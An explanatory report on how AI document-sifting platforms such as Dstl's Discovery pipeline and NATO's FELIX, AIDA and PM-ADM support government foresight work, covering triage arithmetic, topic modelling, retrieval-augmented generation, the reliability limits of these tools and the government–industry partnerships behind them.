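# AI document-sifting platforms in government foresight: how they work, how reliable they are and who oversees them

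## What does a government foresight team do, and why does it have too much to read?

AI document-sifting platforms are software that sorts, searches and summarises large collections of documents and answers questions about them. Government foresight teams, which study how the world may change over the coming decades, have started to use these platforms because they gather far more material than their members can read. Many of the newer platforms contain a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that processes and generates language in response to instructions. An analyst can give an LLM a long report, ask for half a page on what it implies for shipping, and have an answer in seconds. The model generates that answer from patterns in its training text as well as from the report, so it can produce fluent sentences that are false.

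Defence bodies have briefly described some of the AI used for reports they meant to publish, but they have disclosed very little about tools that run on secret material. Most evidence therefore comes from unclassified defence work, civilian offices and laboratory tests, and a result from one setting may not apply in another.

### Foresight, horizon scanning and weak signals

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to improve present decisions. A navy that orders a ship today may still be sailing it in 2055. Nobody knows what the world will look like by then, but a foresight team can describe four or five coherent possibilities, and planners can ask whether the ship would be useful in each. The Government Office for Science, in *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025), uses "futures" for this general way of thinking and "foresight" for particular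 methods, such as scenarios. Defence writers tend to use "foresight" for both.

Horizon scanning, another of the methods, is the systematic search of many sources for weak signals, which are early, faint signs of developments that may later matter. A weak signal might be a trade journal's note that one insurer has stopped covering one port, or a patent from a company in an unrelated industry. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which prepares the alliance's future forces, observed in *NATO Allied Foresight Conference to Turn Future Insight into Alliance Advantage* (2026) that such signs appear in social, political, economic and environmental news as well as in technology. It added that faint signs can compound into serious disruption and that noticing them early gives time to adapt. But most odd items in trade journals lead nowhere, and on the day of publication the one that will matter in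 fifteen years looks much like the rest.

### How foresight differs from intelligence

An intelligence assessment judges what is happening now or is likely to happen soon. A typical example is the 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. It mainly covers threats in the next year and uses information available on 14 March 2026. Presidential briefings also tend to focus on the near term. Gregory Treverton chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, from 2014 to 2017. In *Why the director of national intelligence needs more than political loyalty* (2026), he described the usual questions in these briefings as immediate and tactical, such as the situation on the ground in Ukraine. He also described efforts to interest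 presidents in longer-term matters, such as where relations between Russia and China are heading. Intelligence and foresight therefore overlap, though a one-year assessment clearly differs from a study that runs to 2055.

Foresight practitioners also expect to be judged differently from intelligence analysts. An analyst who calls an invasion unlikely can turn out to be wrong, but foresight practitioners mostly decline to be scored that way. NATO Allied Command Transformation's (2026) report on NATO's 2025 foresight conference in Rome records a point from a panel's question session that foresight should be judged on how well it shapes thinking and decisions, not on accurate prediction. That is a reasonable standard for work about the 2050s, but it leaves an outsider with little to check.

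Foresight teams and intelligence agencies overlap a good deal in staff and sources. In June 2023 analysts from both fields, including people who produce the American and British long-range studies, met in Washington to exchange methods. Joseph Voros, a futurist who took part, had long thought of the two professions as cousins but came away seeing them as fraternal twins, he wrote in *NATO's Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024) on his blog, The Voroscope. NATO begins its own long-range studies with a survey of the political, military, economic and social environment and works intelligence assessments into it, according to *Deconstructing the Causal Layers within NATO* (2026). Intelligence agencies also consult outsiders. The State Department's intelligence bureau hosted dozens of workshops and exchanges with them for the last American study, according to the acknowledgements in the National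 Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*.

### One product from reading to publication

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) gives the fullest public account of how a defence foresight team works. The ministry's in-house think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, runs the programme, which grew out of the 1998 defence review and published its first edition in 2003. The seventh edition, *Out to 2055*, came out on 27 September 2024 and runs to 456 pages, according to the ministry. Its emerging findings had already informed the 2023 update of the government's main security and foreign policy review.

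The centre's Futures Team included British officers and civil servants and embedded colleagues from Australia, Brazil, Finland, Germany and Sweden. It divided the world into nine regions and five shared spaces (the Arctic, the Antarctic, the oceans, space and cyberspace) and assigned each to a group. The groups collected data, did original research, held workshops and visited 40 countries, in person or virtually. They produced more than 60 research papers, drew on 47 academic institutions and dealt with over 10,000 people. The team then re-examined the regional trends by theme (society, the economy, the environment, technology, conflict and the world order) to see where they matched and where they diverged. Outside specialists tested the logic and evidence, and the team reviewed the findings for contradictions.

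This work produced six drivers of change: competition between powers, demographic pressure, climate and environment, technology and connectivity, economic and energy transition, and inequality and the strain it puts on governments. Under these are 22 trends, for example that the average age of the world's population will rise, or that geopolitical rivalry will slow trade. The UK Ministry of Defence also plotted each trend by its likely impact on global security and by how uncertain its course is, a judgement it labels subjective. It mapped how the trends affect one another and found almost all of them connected. The team then wrote five scenarios that describe hypothetical paths to a future world order. Because the team assumes that nobody can predict the future, some passages deliberately seem to contradict one another.

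The team did use AI, but the ministry describes this only briefly. It lists an "artificial intelligence-based literature review" with surveys and statistical modelling among the specialist techniques that helped the team trace the knock-on effects of trends. The centre also had approval to test the potential of LLMs, and the Futures Team always cross-checked the results. The ministry mentions several proprietary data analysis programs too. Its methodology section doesn't name any products or say how many papers the AI review covered or how often the cross-checks found an error, and readers can't tell which findings relied on AI. The study is evidence that a serious defence team found such tools worth using on an unclassified product, but it doesn't show how reliable they were. The models the team tested are also at least two years older than those on sale in late 2026. Later papers will build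 on the study, and some of them will probably be classified.

### NATO's version

The closest comparison is NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024), which looks ahead to 2043. The command had let its foresight series lapse for six years before reviving it in 2022. Research ran from October 2022 to 15 November 2023 and relied heavily on seven workshops, a conference and a seminar, with about 800 participants. (The press release, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Unveiling the Future* (2024), lists ten workshops.) The analysts also used "AI-assisted horizon scanning tools", a literature search and outside advice. They identified 170 trends and reduced them to seven drivers, with climate breakdown first.

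The command says even less about its AI than the British ministry does. It names no scanning tool in its methodology and does not separate the trends software found from those participants brought. People presumably did the checking in the workshops, where allies tested the seven drivers, but nobody has published a comparison of the list before and after the workshops.

NATO's team also handled its futures differently. It sketched four worlds, dropped the calmest one, with little disruption and much cooperation, as improbable, and explored only the harshest in detail. The command calls the study "decidedly risk-oriented", because defence planners want to know the most demanding case. This focus also affects how a team reads. A team looking for danger will probably rate a document about a successful fisheries treaty as less useful than a team looking for every kind of change would. By October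 2025 the command was working towards the next edition, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Allied Foresight Conference 2025* (2025).

### What became of Global Trends

NATO's bibliography includes the previous British study and its American counterpart, *Global Trends 2040*, published in March 2021. Foresight teams read one another's work, so they lose a source when a series ends, as the American one has. According to *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a hostile column on the closure, the American series began in 1997, and a new edition came out every four or five years, looking 15 to 20 years ahead.

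On 20 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a reorganisation that abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the office within the National Intelligence Council that wrote the reports. According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, she did so because her staff had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional analytic tradecraft standards (the rules on sourcing, uncertainty and argument for intelligence assessments) and pushed a political agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. ODNI cited no particular passage. Former officials instead said the report's treatment of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to a New York Times account relayed in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

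Both accounts could be partly true, since a draft can be both badly sourced and politically unwelcome. But a clash with a president's priorities is not in itself a fault of sourcing or argument, and outsiders cannot judge the rest of the charge without seeing the draft.

The same reorganisation made AI a priority in analytic work, with a promise that machines would not replace staff, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees in February 2025 and expected about 1,300 after the cuts, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Gabbard was due to leave office at the end of June 2026, and the series does not appear to have been revived. Some of the council's former forecasters still work privately on annual lists of risks, such as the Stimson Center's *Top Ten Global Risks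 for 2026*. The Center for Climate & Security (2026), which objected to the cuts from the start, argues that they leave the United States with a blind spot for slow-moving problems such as climate and public health.

### Why there is too much to read

Foresight teams have too much to read mainly because their subject is so broad. An analyst who follows one country's submarines can ignore nearly everything published, but a foresight team covers everything from birth rates to the seabed, and a weak signal may appear in a field that nobody on the team follows. Neither the British ministry nor NATO has said in its methodology how many documents it collected, but the sixty research papers and 170 trends suggest that the number was large.

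A team can reduce its reading through triage, automatic sorting that decides which documents an analyst sees first, or sees at all. Three numbers describe how well triage works. The base rate is the share of documents in the whole collection that are useful. The hit rate, which engineers call precision, is the share of documents shown to analysts that prove useful. Recall is the share of the collection's useful documents that the system finds.

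In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 documents, 20 are useful, so the base rate is 2%. If the software finds 15 of the 20 and also lets through 5% of the 980 useless ones, or 49, analysts have 64 documents to read instead of 1,000. Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The hit rate is 15 out of 64, or about 23%, so roughly three in four of the documents analysts read are still useless.

Now let the useful documents become rarer, as weak signals tend to be, while the software stays exactly as good. If only 4 of the 1,000 are useful, it finds 3 of them and lets through about 50 of the others. Recall is still 75%, but the hit rate has dropped to about 6%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of useless documents that slip through, then

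hit rate = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, useless documents make up most of the denominator unless *f* is tiny too. A vendor's hit rate from a collection rich in useful documents is therefore a poor guide to the hit rate a foresight team would get. The team could set the software to let more documents through, which would usually raise recall and lower the hit rate. At the extreme, showing all 1,000 documents gives perfect recall but saves no reading.

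The arithmetic also depends on someone being able to tell which documents are useful. In foresight, that is often a matter of opinion, and it may take a decade to find out.

Even where the answer is clear, it is easier to notice that the software has passed on a useless document than that it has held back a useful one. In the first example, an analyst notices the 49 documents that weren't useful within a day or two, but the 5 useful ones that the software held back are among 936 that nobody has opened. If the analyst read 100 of those at random, they would find about 0.5 useful documents on average.

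## How does an AI platform turn a document collection into a reading list or an answer?

The platforms that governments have described in public follow three broad designs. A triage funnel narrows a huge collection to a short reading list. A question-answering system finds passages relevant to an analyst's question and drafts an answer from them. A monitoring system compares each new document with a stored model of how the world works and flags any that might change that model. Products often combine the three designs, and AI agents, which search in many steps, can work on top of any of them.

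Each design can lose or garble a useful document, and an invented example helps to show where. Suppose four marine biologists in northern Norway post a paper on their university's website. They attached a laser instrument to a disused telephone cable on the seabed and listened to cod spawning by measuring tiny strains in the fibre. The paper is in Norwegian, with an English title and abstract that are entirely about cod. On page 9 the biologists mention that the cable also picked up small boats passing at night with their engines barely running. A navy would want to know that, because there are many old cables on the seabed.

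### The triage funnel: Dstl's Discovery pipeline

The best-documented example in defence is at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence. Its analysts look for new science and technology with military implications. They needed to be able to find and assess more material with the same number of people, according to *Horizon Scanning / Technology Watch Software Platforms and Advanced Knowledge Analytics*, a request for information that Dstl sent to software suppliers in 2021. Dstl's Discovery team has since built an automated pipeline, and the AI firm Faculty supplied part of the platform.

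Most of what outsiders know about the pipeline comes from two short texts by the Government Analysis Function, which supports analysts across the British civil service and gave the team an award in 2025. The fuller text, *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*, lists five steps.

The pipeline first collects academic and "non-traditional" material from public online sources. Dstl hasn't published a list of the sources or languages, though in 2021 it asked suppliers which countries their content came from, whether they translated it and how often they updated it. The cod paper gets in only if the pipeline collects from that university's site or from an index that does, because later steps can't add a paper that was never collected.

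### Topic modelling

In the second step, the pipeline groups millions of papers into 1,000 topics and 50,000 sub-topics. It uses topic modelling, in which software sorts documents by subject without anyone listing the subjects beforehand. This suits horizon scanning because scanners often don't know what they are looking for. A systematic review of medical evidence starts by defining its topic, whereas a horizon scan often searches beyond the known domain, according to *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025).

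Dstl hasn't said which method it uses. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Study Group Final Report* (2023) covers a study for Dstl on using topic modelling to find new trends in scientific literature. A Canadian research prototype shows how one popular method, BERTopic, works. Ebadi, Auger and Gauthier (2024), in *WISDOM*, collected 9,046 English-language papers on underwater sensing from 2004 to 2021. They had no access to the full texts and used only titles and abstracts. A language model turned each paper into an embedding, a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The software compressed these lists and treated each dense cluster of papers as a topic. It then picked out the words that were unusually common in each cluster, and other models wrote a label from a sample of its papers. The result was 73 topics, including underwater fish tracking and submarine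 mine detection.

Papers in the thin regions between clumps become outliers, and Ebadi and colleagues removed them. The paper counts for their 73 topics add up to 4,819, so nearly half of the collection belongs to no listed topic. The share is lower but still large in laboratory tests on standard text collections. BERTopic left out 18.8% of documents on average and 27.8% of one set of news articles, according to *TriTopic* (2026), which presents a rival method, so the comparison isn't independent. Outliers can still be good, relevant papers. An outlier may lie midway between two topics, as *Mapping Literature Landscapes with Data-Driven Discovery* (2024) notes. The cod paper does, being half fisheries and half fibre optics, and so would many of the odd combinations that foresight teams hope to find.

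A team can instead assign every outlier to the nearest topic. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, did this after the first pass left 49.9% of posts without a topic. *TriTopic* reports a more elaborate method that places every document and still matches the reference categories better than BERTopic does. It scores 0.575 against BERTopic's 0.510, where 1 is a perfect match. But forcing documents into topics tends to blur the topics, and unusual documents can still be missed. The cod paper would probably end up among hundreds of papers on fish stocks, where nobody interested in submarines would look.

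A platform can also let a document belong to several topics at once. In *A Bibliometric Horizon Scanning Methodology for Identifying Emerging Topics* (2022), Javier, Masimore and colleagues, including co-authors from the US Navy, sorted about 14 million publications, patents and grants into 10,000 topics this way. A document could be, for example, 70% fisheries and 30% optics. Analysts then named the topics by hand and ignored those that mixed unrelated subjects or contained no specific technology, so a useful document could still be missed if its topic was ignored.

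Once the papers are in topics, software can measure which topics are growing. Javier and colleagues assumed that a topic grows in proportion to its size. If *N* is the number of papers, *t* the time in years and *k* the growth constant, then

d*N*/d*t* = *kN*, which gives *N* = *N*₀e^(*kt*) and a yearly growth of 100(e^*k* − 1)%.

A topic that goes from 10 papers to 20 in a year has the same *k* (about 0.69) and the same growth (100%) as one that goes from 1,000 to 2,000, so small new topics can rank alongside large old ones. But growth figures for small topics are noisy, since going from 4 papers to 5 counts as 25% growth. Javier and colleagues fitted the curve to all five years of data, not just the first and last, and reported the margin of error for each topic.

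Ebadi and colleagues used a similar test, calling a topic a weak signal if it was small but growing and a strong signal if it was large and growing. Across three six-year periods, eighteen topics were weak signals at least once, and none became a strong signal in a later period. Most weak signals may lead nowhere, or the method may flag the wrong ones, and it is impossible to tell which from a study of a single field. The topics can also be muddled. The software's leading keywords for "China's Military Modernization" in 2015 were "chick", "parent" and "young", presumably because it had put a few papers on seabirds in that topic.

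### The graph search, the filters and the scores

Growth statistics need several papers, so Discovery's third step suits the lone cod paper better. In that step, the team used a graph database, which stores items as points and the relations between them as links, to find weakly linked papers that might be novel or disruptive. The Government Analysis Function doesn't explain what the links represent, but citations are a common choice. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) describes a public map by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The map draws on more than 259 million publications and has nearly 87,000 clusters of papers that often cite one another.

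A paper that hardly connects to any cluster may contain an original idea. It may also be brand new, obscure or badly indexed, so this step probably finds many useless papers too. The cod paper cites a lot of fish research and a couple of engineering papers, so the search could well bring it back after topic modelling had dropped it. According to the Government Analysis Function's *AiG Awards Hall of Fame*, one award judge singled out this "weak links" test and praised the team for recognising that the filtering wasn't perfect and looking for edge cases.

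The fourth step keeps recent articles that match a list of more than 200 key phrases. Phrase filters take little computing power, and an analyst can see exactly why an article passed. Civilian scanners use related methods. The UK Government Office for Science's *Automating Horizon Scanning using Artificial intelligence (AI)* describes software that flags key phrases in large amounts of text for the office's scanners to investigate. Probasco and Schoeberl avoided keywords because someone has to guess the relevant words in advance, and the guesses favour what people already know. The cod paper would pass if Dstl's list includes "fibre-optic sensing" but fail if the nearest phrase is "anti-submarine warfare". The recency test could also exclude an older paper that has only just become important.

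In the last step, an LLM assesses each remaining document against a range of criteria. The Discovery team wrote the prompts (the instructions to the model), which deal partly with the science's potential for defence. The team hasn't published the prompts, the criteria or the model's name, or said whether the model receives the full text. A paper about cod with defence-relevant material on page 9 would probably score low if the model received only the abstract. With the full text, that material might raise the score, or the eight pages about fish might outweigh it. The score could also depend on whether the prompt asks about military uses of "the research" or of anything in the paper.

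Even the order of the reading list can cause an analyst to miss a paper. Faculty's *Speeding up the process of finding emerging science and technology with AI* mentions algorithms that recommend articles based on past activity. An analyst who has spent a month reading about drones may therefore be shown more articles about drones.

### Discovery's figures

One working defence system triages more than 300,000 articles a month from public sources, and up to 40% of those that analysts go on to read are useful. Before the system existed, analysts read up to 800 articles a month by hand and found about 1% of them useful, or about eight articles. The figures come from the Government Analysis Function, which published them to celebrate the award-winning project.

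The main gap in the published accounts is the number of articles that analysts now read. Without it, nobody outside can tell whether the team finds more than it used to or the same amount with less reading. At a 40% hit rate, 20 articles would yield the same eight finds as before, while 800 would yield 320. One account counts an actionable insight as a hit, while the other counts a new signal, which is a looser test. "Up to" suggests that 40% was the best result, not the average. There is also no figure for recall, which can't be calculated from the hit rate.

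Recall matters especially when documents pass through several filters, because the losses multiply. If each of five steps independently keeps 90% of the useful documents, 59% (0.9⁵) survive all five. At 80% a step, 33% survive. Discovery may do better than this, since the graph search seems to recover papers as well as remove them, but the Government Analysis Function describes the techniques as progressively filtering out articles that are less likely to be relevant. Defence Online (2026) also reported the launch of AiTASHA, a project on AI triage for intelligence analysis that Dstl and a civilian research council support.

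### From sorting post to answering questions: NATO's FELIX and AIDA

NATO Allied Command Transformation, whose foresight studies already rely partly on AI-assisted scanning, has built two tools for staff work that show how sorting documents leads to answering questions about them. The first, AI FELIX, initially handled incoming mail at the command's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, which receives 100 to 200 formal documents a day. Two people used to file each document, add details such as its author, subject and security classification, and work out who had to act on it.

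FELIX, a tool used by NATO Allied Command Transformation, identifies documents and decides who should read them using a mixture of fixed rules and machine learning. In *NATO's First Machine-Learning Tool* (2024), an interview in The Three Swords, the magazine of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, its developers said they encoded the command's filing directives and also trained the software on about 20,000 past items, because staff sometimes made judgements that the directives didn't cover. By the end of 2019, staff were reviewing the software's recommendations instead of doing the work themselves. The developers reported an 80% cut in the time needed to process the daily post, and the command's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeats that figure, but neither source explains how it was measured. The developers also said that FELIX was no worse than people at judging what a document is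 and who should read it, but they gave no error rate for either.

The command ran FELIX over its whole archive, and staff now find old documents partly through the labels it attached. A misrouted letter is usually a small problem because somebody eventually asks where it went, but a report with the wrong subject label may stay hidden for years because nobody knows to ask for it. The developers then arranged about 600,000 documents, tasks and people by similarity in one database, much as the Canadian prototype did with its papers. This "Knowledge Universe", which one developer compared to Netflix, recommends new files to each user based on what that user has liked before.

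The second tool, AIDA, answers questions in ordinary language. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches relevant passages and then an LLM answers from them. AIDA runs on NATO's classified network, covers hundreds of thousands of documents at several levels of secrecy and cites sources in its answers. NATO hasn't published its technical details, but RAG systems generally work similarly.

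Before anyone asks a question, the software splits every document into passages, typically a few hundred words long. It turns each passage into an embedding and stores it. When a question comes in, the software turns that into an embedding too and measures how close it is to each passage. The usual measure for a question *q* and a passage *p* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|).

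The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their lengths. A result of 1 means that the lists point the same way, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The software takes the few closest passages, gives them to the LLM with the question and asks for an answer that cites them.

Suppose someone has added the cod paper to such a system, and an officer asks whether old seabed cables can detect boats. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, but this example uses three, which stand for boats, cables and fish. Each list below has length 1, so the similarity is the top line of the formula.

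| Text | Boats, cables, fish | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's question | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | – |
| A report on a ship that repairs cables | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.94 |
| A notice about mooring boats | (1, 0, 0) | 0.60 |
| Page 9 of the cod paper, as one passage | (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) | 0.58 |
| The remark about boats, as its own passage | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 |

If the system fetches two passages and treats page 9 as a single passage, the officer gets an answer based on cable repairs and moorings. If it happens to split the page so that the remark about boats is separate from the text about fish, that remark ranks first. The officer can't see how the system split the page. Developers can reduce the risk by using a second model to rank the passages or by fetching more of them, though the LLM then has more irrelevant text to process.

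Some documents are left out of the comparison. NATO's developers say that its repositories contain millions of documents and that AIDA covers hundreds of thousands. They also say that FELIX can't show people anything they aren't cleared to see. If AIDA has the same protection, as one would expect, two officers with different clearances can ask it the same question and get different answers, because the search skips different files for each.

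The LLM can also distort what the search has found. It may produce a claim that Norwegian researchers have shown that old cables detect submarines, with a citation to a real paper that mentions only small boats. It may also merge a current policy with the version it replaced. The developers told The Three Swords that citations make answers traceable and reduce the risk of hallucinations, meaning statements or citations that the system presents as fact but that no source supports. This is reasonable because readers can open the sources, but someone still has to check that each source supports the claim.

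The research institute RAND uses the same design. RAND's *Data Science Lab* describes question-answering over curated collections, and "air-gapped" versions, cut off from outside networks, for classified material. An air-gapped system is safer for secrets, but it can't look anything up online, so its answers are only as current as the last documents loaded into it.

### Continuous monitoring: NATO's PM-ADM

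A question-answering system answers only what users ask, so it can miss weak signals, which by nature nobody has thought to ask about. NATO's Political-Military Assisted Decision Making project (PM-ADM) is a design for software that runs without a user's question. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes it as an emerging capability that will run round the clock and take in data from older command systems and open sources.

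PM-ADM is built around an ontology, an organised description of the things that matter to NATO and the relations between them. An ontology might record that Company A owns Port B and that Port B supplies fuel to Air Base C, and it might include a rule that whoever owns a supplier, directly or indirectly, can affect whatever the supplier serves. When a news item says that Company D has bought Company A, language software adds this as a new relation. Reasoning software then applies the rule and concludes that Company D can affect Air Base C, although no document mentions the two together. PM-ADM uses standards such as the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which let people write relations and rules in a form that a computer can process. The system adds the conclusions to its stored knowledge, and software agents look for gaps in that knowledge and suggest ways to fill them.

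A funnel keeps or discards whole documents, while a monitoring system breaks each document into small statements and can lose the context. If the news item said that Company D was *considering* a purchase and the software stored a purchase, the conclusion about the air base is false. Because conclusions become part of the knowledge base, later reasoning can build on the mistake. The software may also merge two companies with nearly the same name and record everything that either of them owned as belonging to one company.

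The ontology also limits what the system can pick up. PM-ADM adds new information when it may affect NATO's strategic priorities, so it depends on people having described those priorities well. An ontology written by people who worry about sabotage will probably list seabed cables as things to protect. It would not connect cables with detecting boats, so the system would treat the cod paper as news about fish. Somebody can add the missing relation once they have thought of it, but by then the use of cables to detect boats is hardly a weak signal.

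The command has published no test results for PM-ADM. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a set of slides by the chief data officer of NATO's operational headquarters in Europe, describes a related method. The software extracts people, places and things from raw intelligence reports, suggests relations between them and assembles a graph, which analysts use to list an opponent's forces for wargames. Gustave says the problem is that analysts take too long to read the reports. The slides also mention "fuzzy matching", which identifies the same item under different spellings. This is the obvious remedy for inconsistent names, but it is also likely to merge some separate items by mistake.

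### Agents that do the research

An AI agent is an LLM running in software that lets it use tools such as search engines, databases and other programs, step by step, until it finishes a task. Basic RAG searches once, while an agent can make a plan, run a search, read the results, revise what it is looking for and search again. By late 2026 the leading commercial models routinely work this way, alone or in teams, and can spend hours on one question.

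NATO has published similar plans. In 2024 one of FELIX's developers looked forward to every staff officer leading several agents. One would research a topic, another would draft the presentation, a third would check its facts and a fourth would challenge its conclusions, and the officer would review the result. In April 2025 NATO Allied Command Transformation still listed such teams among AIDA's future capabilities. Gustave's 2026 slides include AI agents in a diagram of military software but don't describe what the agents do. None of these sources documents agents doing foresight research in a defence body, or how well they do it.

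In theory, this design is better suited than the others to finding the cod paper. An agent looking into ways to detect boats might start with engineering papers, find one that cites the Norwegian biologists, open their paper in full, translate page 9 and report the remark, without being limited by a phrase list or cluster. But it might just as easily follow a different citation or stop after forty documents, and a second run of the same question might take another route. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* warns that mixing the searching and filtering stages makes a scan harder to reproduce. Agents mix them constantly, since each result shapes the next search. A team that wants to know what an agent passed over needs a log of every search and every document that it opened and rejected.

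Long tasks can also introduce errors. A model can process only so much text at once, so an agent that works for hours has to condense its earlier reading into notes. "The cable registered small boats on three calm nights" may become "cables detect boats", and the drafting agent may see only the notes. A checking agent that compares the draft with the notes will find that they agree, so it can catch the error only by going back to the original document.

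## Who builds these platforms, and what does each side of the partnership get?

Governments may commission a firm to build a document-sifting platform, license a finished product, develop one jointly with a contractor, build their own or turn to a public research body. This choice largely determines who can inspect the software, who measures its results and who can switch it off. Much of the public detail comes from suppliers' publicity.

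### Commissioned and licensed software

Dstl commissioned Faculty to build part of its Discovery platform. Faculty first studied how the analysts worked and which manual steps software could take over. It then built the triage tool and a shared online store where analysts save promising articles, add evidence and context, and work on them together. Software made for one team can fit its habits closely, but that team bears the whole cost of development. Faculty doesn't say what Dstl paid.

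A licence spreads the cost over many customers and lets a team start quickly. Adarga, a London firm, sells a finished product called Vantage, which collects documents, translates them from more than 75 languages, connects related ones and answers questions with links to its sources. Defence Support, a branch of the UK Ministry of Defence, began using it in September 2024 to study threats to British military operations, according to European Security & Defence. In July 2025 Defence Support renewed the licence for several years and bought extra AI services to help spot threats to military supply chains. *Adarga awarded expanded AI contract with MOD* (Baxter, 2025) places this contract within a wider agreement from that January, worth up to £12 million in total, but gives no separate price for Vantage.

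Vantage could give an English-speaking analyst a readable version of the Norwegian cod paper if Adarga had collected it. Customers probably have less control over what Adarga collects than Dstl has over its own pipeline, because the supplier of a licensed product usually chooses the sources and models.

### Joint development: GAMECHANGER

The US Defense Department and the contractor Booz Allen built GAMECHANGER to search the department's rules. A retrospective of it by the think tank Brookings is far more detailed than the public accounts of Discovery or Vantage.

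Jacqueline Tame, an official who had seen poor knowledge of the rules hamper counter-terrorism planning, proposed the tool in late 2018. She wanted software that would check whether policy allowed a given mission. A few colleagues wrote code that linked policy documents to one another, but the department's security rules kept them from moving it off their own computers onto a shared network. They couldn't get the usual free programming tools either, and concluded that they needed a company.

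The department's AI centre added the project to an existing Booz Allen contract for Advana, the department's central data store. In March 2020 a joint team of 25 to 30 people began building the tool on Booz Allen's computers, and a first version went live in May. By then Tame had taken a bigger job. Without her the team settled for a simpler product, which one developer called a "Google for DOD policies". It finds policies and maps the references between them, but it doesn't determine whether an action is allowed.

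GAMECHANGER received between $8 million and $15 million from 2019 to 2024, and it grew from about 20 users in 2022 to 21,000 in 2025. The partners made the code public, and the FBI and the government's satellite-mapping agency now run their own versions. Brookings judges the project a success, although general-purpose generative AI tools have since overtaken it. Some of these can answer questions in ordinary language, which GAMECHANGER can't, but nobody has tuned them to the department's peculiar policy language.

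The Brookings study of GAMECHANGER relied on interviews with people who built or used the tool and on Booz Allen's usage data, and a Google grant fund supported the study. GAMECHANGER searches unclassified rules, where a user usually knows what kind of document to look for. Readers can therefore learn a lot from its history about how such partnerships work, but very little about how well software finds weak signals.

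### Tools that governments build themselves

The CIA built its own generative AI platform, Osiris, to summarise large amounts of open-source material. Analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies use it, according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication for government contractors. The Defense Intelligence Agency has put an LLM called ChatDIA on a top-secret network. An agency that writes its own search software and interface can still depend on a company for the underlying model, and ExecutiveBiz doesn't report whose models these tools use. It also gives no error rates for them.

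The CIA intends to go further. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that on 9 April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said it would put AI "coworkers" into its analytic platforms. They would help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, according to Government Executive (2026). Ellis promised that AI wouldn't do the analysts' thinking for them, but the key judgements it would help draft are an assessment's main conclusions. He expected the coworkers to be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, and officers to manage teams of AI agents within ten. He also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, which Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described as written with no human involvement. The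 agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, also wants AI tools. Its cybersecurity chief said in September 2026 that AI would greatly speed up work that takes days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wants "access to all the models" on the market but wouldn't say which ones the agency uses now, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. The CIA has opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships, which has already talked to Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX, according to Collins's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026). These are all statements of intent, and neither agency has published results.

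Canada uses a public laboratory, the National Research Council, for some of this work. The council builds weak-signal tools for the country's defence research agency, including the prototype that sorted papers on underwater sensing. An earlier version covered hypersonics, according to the National Research Council of Canada's *Defence mechanism*. Alain Auger, who leads the defence agency's foresight unit, says that it uses only peer-reviewed papers and doesn't rely on commercial reports. This arrangement keeps both the software and the choice of sources in public hands. The peer-review rule would also exclude the cod paper, which the biologists only posted on a university website. Public builders also assess their own work, since the council's assurance that the hypersonics prototype is robust comes from the people who built it.

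### What each side gains

Governments gain speed, as well as skills that they struggle to retain in-house. A member of GAMECHANGER's original government team said in late 2024 that building even simple applications without a private company would be "almost impossible". Another said the work did not help staff advance in the department, which did not assess them on software development. The members of that small team eventually left the department.

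Governments also get newer models. GAMECHANGER was a useful novelty at first but became outdated in about five years, and its owners have no plans to add generative AI to it. A team that licenses a commercial model can expect the supplier to replace it with a better one, often within months.

Firms gain revenue, which matters more to some than to others depending on their size. Baxter considered the expanded contract significant for Adarga. The largest AI companies win much bigger contracts but depend on them less. In July 2025 four AI companies, including Anthropic, signed Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Even if the department had paid Anthropic the full amount in a single year, it would have supplied about 1.4% of the company's annualized revenue as of February 2026,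 which was $14 billion. By May that revenue was above $47 billion, and the share would have been about 0.4%. A small supplier may need the ministry more than the ministry needs it, whereas a leading AI company can afford to refuse a contract term.

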